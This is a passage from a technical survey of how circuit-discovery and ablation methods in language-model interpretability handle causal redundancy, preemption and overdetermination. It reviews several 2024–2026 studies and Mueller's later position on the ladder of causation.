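Preemption requires a more detailed model. If the only variables are the two throws and the breakage, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Suzy's throw passes the test when we imagine that Billy did not throw. If we instead imagine that Suzy did not throw, the breakage depends on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we restore that fact while Suzy is not throwing, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so his throw fails the second condition.

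Halpern later modified the definition so that other variables can be held fixed only at their actual values. We can then show that Suzy's throw is a cause by holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. In a network, the equivalent is to freeze the backup heads at their ordinary activations before ablating the main ones. McGrath and colleagues' direct effect is this kind of test because it keeps everything else at its ordinary value. In 2023, they had suggested that work on actual causality might help decide whether an output is due to the original layer or to the circuits that compensate for it.

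In cases of overdetermination, the modified definition counts the two throws together as the cause, but neither throw alone. What it counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives are available. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. The modified definition counts Jane's dose as part of a cause if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, but not if Julie could have given nothing. Researchers who ablate components face a similar problem, because a component's apparent role can depend on whether they replace its activation with zero or with a value from another input.

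Researchers have begun to apply these definitions to machine learning. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the modified version. The main obstacle is the number of combinations of possible causes and variables to hold fixed that an exact method has to search. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces this search with random sampling. Its method repeatedly draws a set of candidate causes and a set of variables to hold at their actual values. For each draw, it runs the model once with the candidates at their actual values and once with alternatives, then scores the difference in the outcome. It then averages the scores.

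Given an hour on inexpensive hardware, exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. The sampling method reached somewhere between 73 and 145, and at 89 variables it identified causes correctly 85% of the time. This scale approaches the number of attention heads in GPT-2 Small but is far below the number of features in even a very small language model. Urbaniak and colleagues also warn that sampling can miss a cause if only a few rare choices of fixed variables reveal it, and that finding it may take as much computation as an exhaustive search.

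## Late 2024 to November 2026: how researchers used and tested the critique

Researchers soon began to design circuit searches around the two problems Mueller had described. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, looked for whole paths through GPT-2 Small instead of single edges. They first posted the paper in October 2024 and later revised it, and in the revised version they give non-transitivity and preemption as their motivation. (Their example of preemption, two rocks thrown at a bottle at the same time, is what Mueller calls overdetermination.)

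They wanted the paths behind three general skills: using information from the previous word, repeating a pattern that has already appeared, and learning from examples in the prompt. Their method has three steps:

1. Rewrite each layer as an exact sum of 29 simpler parts, so that every path consists of comparable units.
2. For each text, go through the edges one at a time, set each to zero, and delete it if the model's top choice for the next word stays the same.
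3. Repeat this for two altered versions of the text that don't call for the skill. Keep the paths that often survive in the original text but in neither altered version.

To handle non-transitivity, they check the whole path from A through B to C as well as its two links. If all three checks succeed, they conclude that C depends on A. But the boulder story would pass these checks, because the boulder does influence the hiker's survival by making him duck, even though his survival does not depend on the boulder.

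The third step is meant to handle redundancy by comparing all the paths at once, but the second step has already deleted edges one at a time. If either of two edges would be enough on its own, deleting the first changes nothing, so the search discards it before any paths are compared.

They also removed all the paths they had found for a skill. The model then gave its original answer at most 8% of the time, compared with 18 to 30% after they removed 500 random paths. Removing one skill's paths did about as much damage on texts chosen for the other skills. The paths clearly affect the model's answers, but this test doesn't show which skill they serve.

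### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The same four researchers dealt with redundancy more directly in their next paper. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, argue that circuits are incomplete mainly because searches overlook interchangeable edges. They sort the edges that feed into a component B into three kinds of gate:

- In an AND gate, B is active only if all its inputs are.
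- In an OR gate, B is active if at least one input is. The bottle that either rock would have broken is an OR gate.
- In an ADDER gate, B is the sum of its inputs.

They built each gate into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs 1 when it is on and 0 when it is ablated, except that the second head outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then turns the heads' total output *x* into B:

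| Heads that are on | AND: ReLU(*x* − 1) | OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) | ADDER: ReLU(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row and switches one head off. This changes the AND and ADDER gates, but the OR gate stays at 1 because the other head is still on. Denoising starts in the bottom row and switches one head on. This changes the OR and ADDER gates, but the AND gate stays at 0 because the other head is still off.

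They then ran three discovery methods on these models. ACDC removes edges one by one. EAP estimates every edge's effect from gradients. Edge Pruning gives every edge an adjustable weight and optimises all the weights together, with a penalty for keeping too many edges.

With noising, all three methods found both heads in the AND and ADDER gates. In the OR gate, EAP found neither head because it tests each edge with all the others intact. ACDC found one head, and the search order determined which. It removes the first head it tests because doing so doesn't change the output, and then has to keep the second. Edge Pruning also kept one head, and its starting weights determined which. Denoising reversed the results for the AND and OR gates.

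Mueller had asked for toy models with known causes, and these gates provide one for simultaneous overdetermination. They do not cover preemption, because none of the three lets one component keep another inactive. Chen and colleagues write that any circuit can be represented as a combination of the three gates, but a backup that stays inactive until the main component fails does not fit any of them.

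### Combining noising and denoising

Their remedy resembles Mueller's proposal to combine removal with injection. They look for a circuit *C* that does well in both directions:

$$\min_C \; \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p_G(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y \mid x, \tilde{x})\big) + D\big(p_G(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x})\,\|\,p_C(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}, x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the normal input, *x̃* is the altered one, and *D* is the distance between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's. The first term measures how well the circuit reproduces the normal output while all other edges carry altered activations. The second measures how well it reproduces the altered output while all other edges carry normal activations. A limit on the number of edges keeps the circuit small. Each edge needs two tests instead of one, which takes far less computation than testing combinations of edges.

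Comparing the two directions also labels each edge by gate type. An edge belongs to an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. These labels are approximate. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, many ADDER edges look like AND edges, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about the same size.

Even with equal sizes, the rule would mislabel some OR-gate edges. With noising, ACDC and Edge Pruning usually keep one edge of each OR gate. Denoising finds that edge too, so the rule labels it ADDER and labels only the gate's other edges OR.

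The researchers tested the labels in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They removed either one or two edges leading into the same component, with 30 repetitions per component. For AND gates, removing two edges changed the output about as much as removing one, as expected if a single missing input disables the gate. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, partly because the researchers had chosen edges that noising had already failed to detect.

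### More complete circuits, but barely more faithful ones

They compared the combined search with noising alone on three tasks: the name task, continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and an agreement task in which "Many girls insulted" should be followed by "themselves". They used all three discovery methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges.

To measure completeness, they removed each circuit from the model and recorded how much performance the rest of the model lost. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP, which finds no OR edges with noising.

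The combined circuits were also more stable across random seeds. The researchers extracted 30 circuits with different seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For circuits of 5,000 edges on the name task, pairs of combined circuits disagreed on about 127 fewer edges than pairs of noising circuits with ACDC, and about 510 fewer with Edge Pruning. With EAP, which depends less on chance, the difference was about 15.

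Faithfulness barely changed except with EAP, where it improved. The theory predicts little change because a circuit needs only one edge of an OR gate to reproduce the behaviour. Chen and colleagues concede that the small change makes it hard to show directly that their circuits are better than existing ones. The missing edges matter more to someone who plans to edit the model.

The circuits are also relevant to Mueller's acknowledgment that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. In the name task, nearly every OR gate received its edges from components with the same known function, such as several heads that detect repeated patterns and feed into one later head. AND gates usually combined components with different functions. This pattern makes it more plausible that the OR edges are real duplicates and not just weak edges.

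This evidence is still indirect because the distance *D* compares probabilities, so two contributions that add up in the logits can look like an OR gate if the right answer is already close to certain. The results also don't show how common redundancy is, because the share of OR edges depends on the method. ACDC returned nearly equal numbers of all three kinds, while EAP and Edge Pruning returned far fewer OR edges. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, which fits Mueller's expectation that effects in networks usually add up.

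### Many circuits for one task

If a search chooses arbitrarily between interchangeable edges, several different circuits should pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues had shown in 2025 that this happens in small networks trained on logical functions, where they could check every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

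*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, extends the question to pretrained language models. Researchers led by a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt used a copying task in which a model reads a series of unrelated words, sees the first few again, and must supply the word that followed them before. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

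In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, which might suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently.

But the circuits worked almost as well on one another's data as on their own. Edges that appeared in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as in their own. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in all five recovered only about 14% in the largest model, so the searches found mostly the same important edges, but not identical sets.

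To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

They compare the variation between circuits to overdetermination, citing Mueller. When several routes would each be enough, ACDC has to select one, and a small difference in the data can determine which. Their results show that the search is unstable and that several small circuits can perform the same task. But they say that only ablating several circuits together would provide specific evidence that the model contains several independent routes.

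Such a test is needed because each of their own ablations removed a whole circuit, including the shared core, and so could not show whether the edges that varied between circuits were duplicates of one another. The ablations did show that the model had no complete spare mechanism outside the circuit, since accuracy fell to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

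Testing every combination of components is impractical for a whole network but possible for a very small group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026), which does not cite Mueller, measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons.

The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz patched neuron activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the two-step question, and counted the answer as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar".

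| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, flipped by separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The last column shows the number of questions for which two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each flip the answer. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped the answer.

Overdetermination requires two causes that were each sufficient for the original answer, whereas these results show only two sets that can each change it. Suppose that "Scar" leads "Simba" by 3 points and that patching any one of four neurons reduces the lead by 2. These effects add up, so patching any two neurons flips the answer. The first pair and the second pair can therefore each flip it separately, even though no neuron is redundant. If two sets were each sufficient for "Scar", patching either one alone would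 leave the answer unchanged, and only patching both would flip it.

The neurons in Yavuz's experiment behaved much more like the additive example. Adding up the effects of individual neurons predicted the effects of subsets well, with an *R*² of 0.84 to 0.90. On average, a subset had about 80% of the effect that addition would predict, whereas overdetermination makes the joint effect larger than the sum. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed clearly from addition. Separate flipping subsets were also more common when the original lead was small. They occurred in 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4 points and in 4 of 13 with a larger lead, though Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results.

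This is not strong evidence against overdetermination elsewhere in the models. Six of the 12 neurons had the largest measured effects when patched alone, and the other six had the next largest effects by a gradient estimate. Neurons that duplicate each other would tend to score low on both measures, so the selection probably excluded the cases that worried Mueller.

A smaller experiment by Yavuz supports Mueller's advice to vary the intervention. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model therefore relied on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about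 a particular city.

### Mueller's later position

By February 2026, Mueller was also writing about what a positive result can establish. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but does not show that the behaviour has a unique location in the model, because other pathways might produce it equally well. They recommend using noising and denoising together as a practical step towards separating what is necessary from what is sufficient, but ruling out other pathways takes further evidence.

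They organise such claims with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, often called the ladder of causation:

1. Association asks whether A and B occur together. A probe provides this kind of evidence.
2. Intervention asks whether changing A changes B. Ablation and activation patching provide this kind, usually as an average over many prompts.
3. Counterfactuals ask whether, for one particular input, B would have been different if A had been different.

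Evidence from one rung of the ladder does not by itself justify a claim on the next. Mueller's 2024 paper used "counterfactual" broadly, to cover both the second and third rungs. Most of the tests in that paper are interventions, which belong to the second rung. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as going beyond what their rung of evidence supports. They attribute this to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings.

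The line between the upper two rungs is less sharp for networks than for people, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one change. But the researcher still has to specify what else stays fixed, as Joshi and colleagues stress. For example, whether GPT-2 Small would still have answered "Mary" without its Name Mover Heads may depend on whether the backup heads' outputs are allowed to change.
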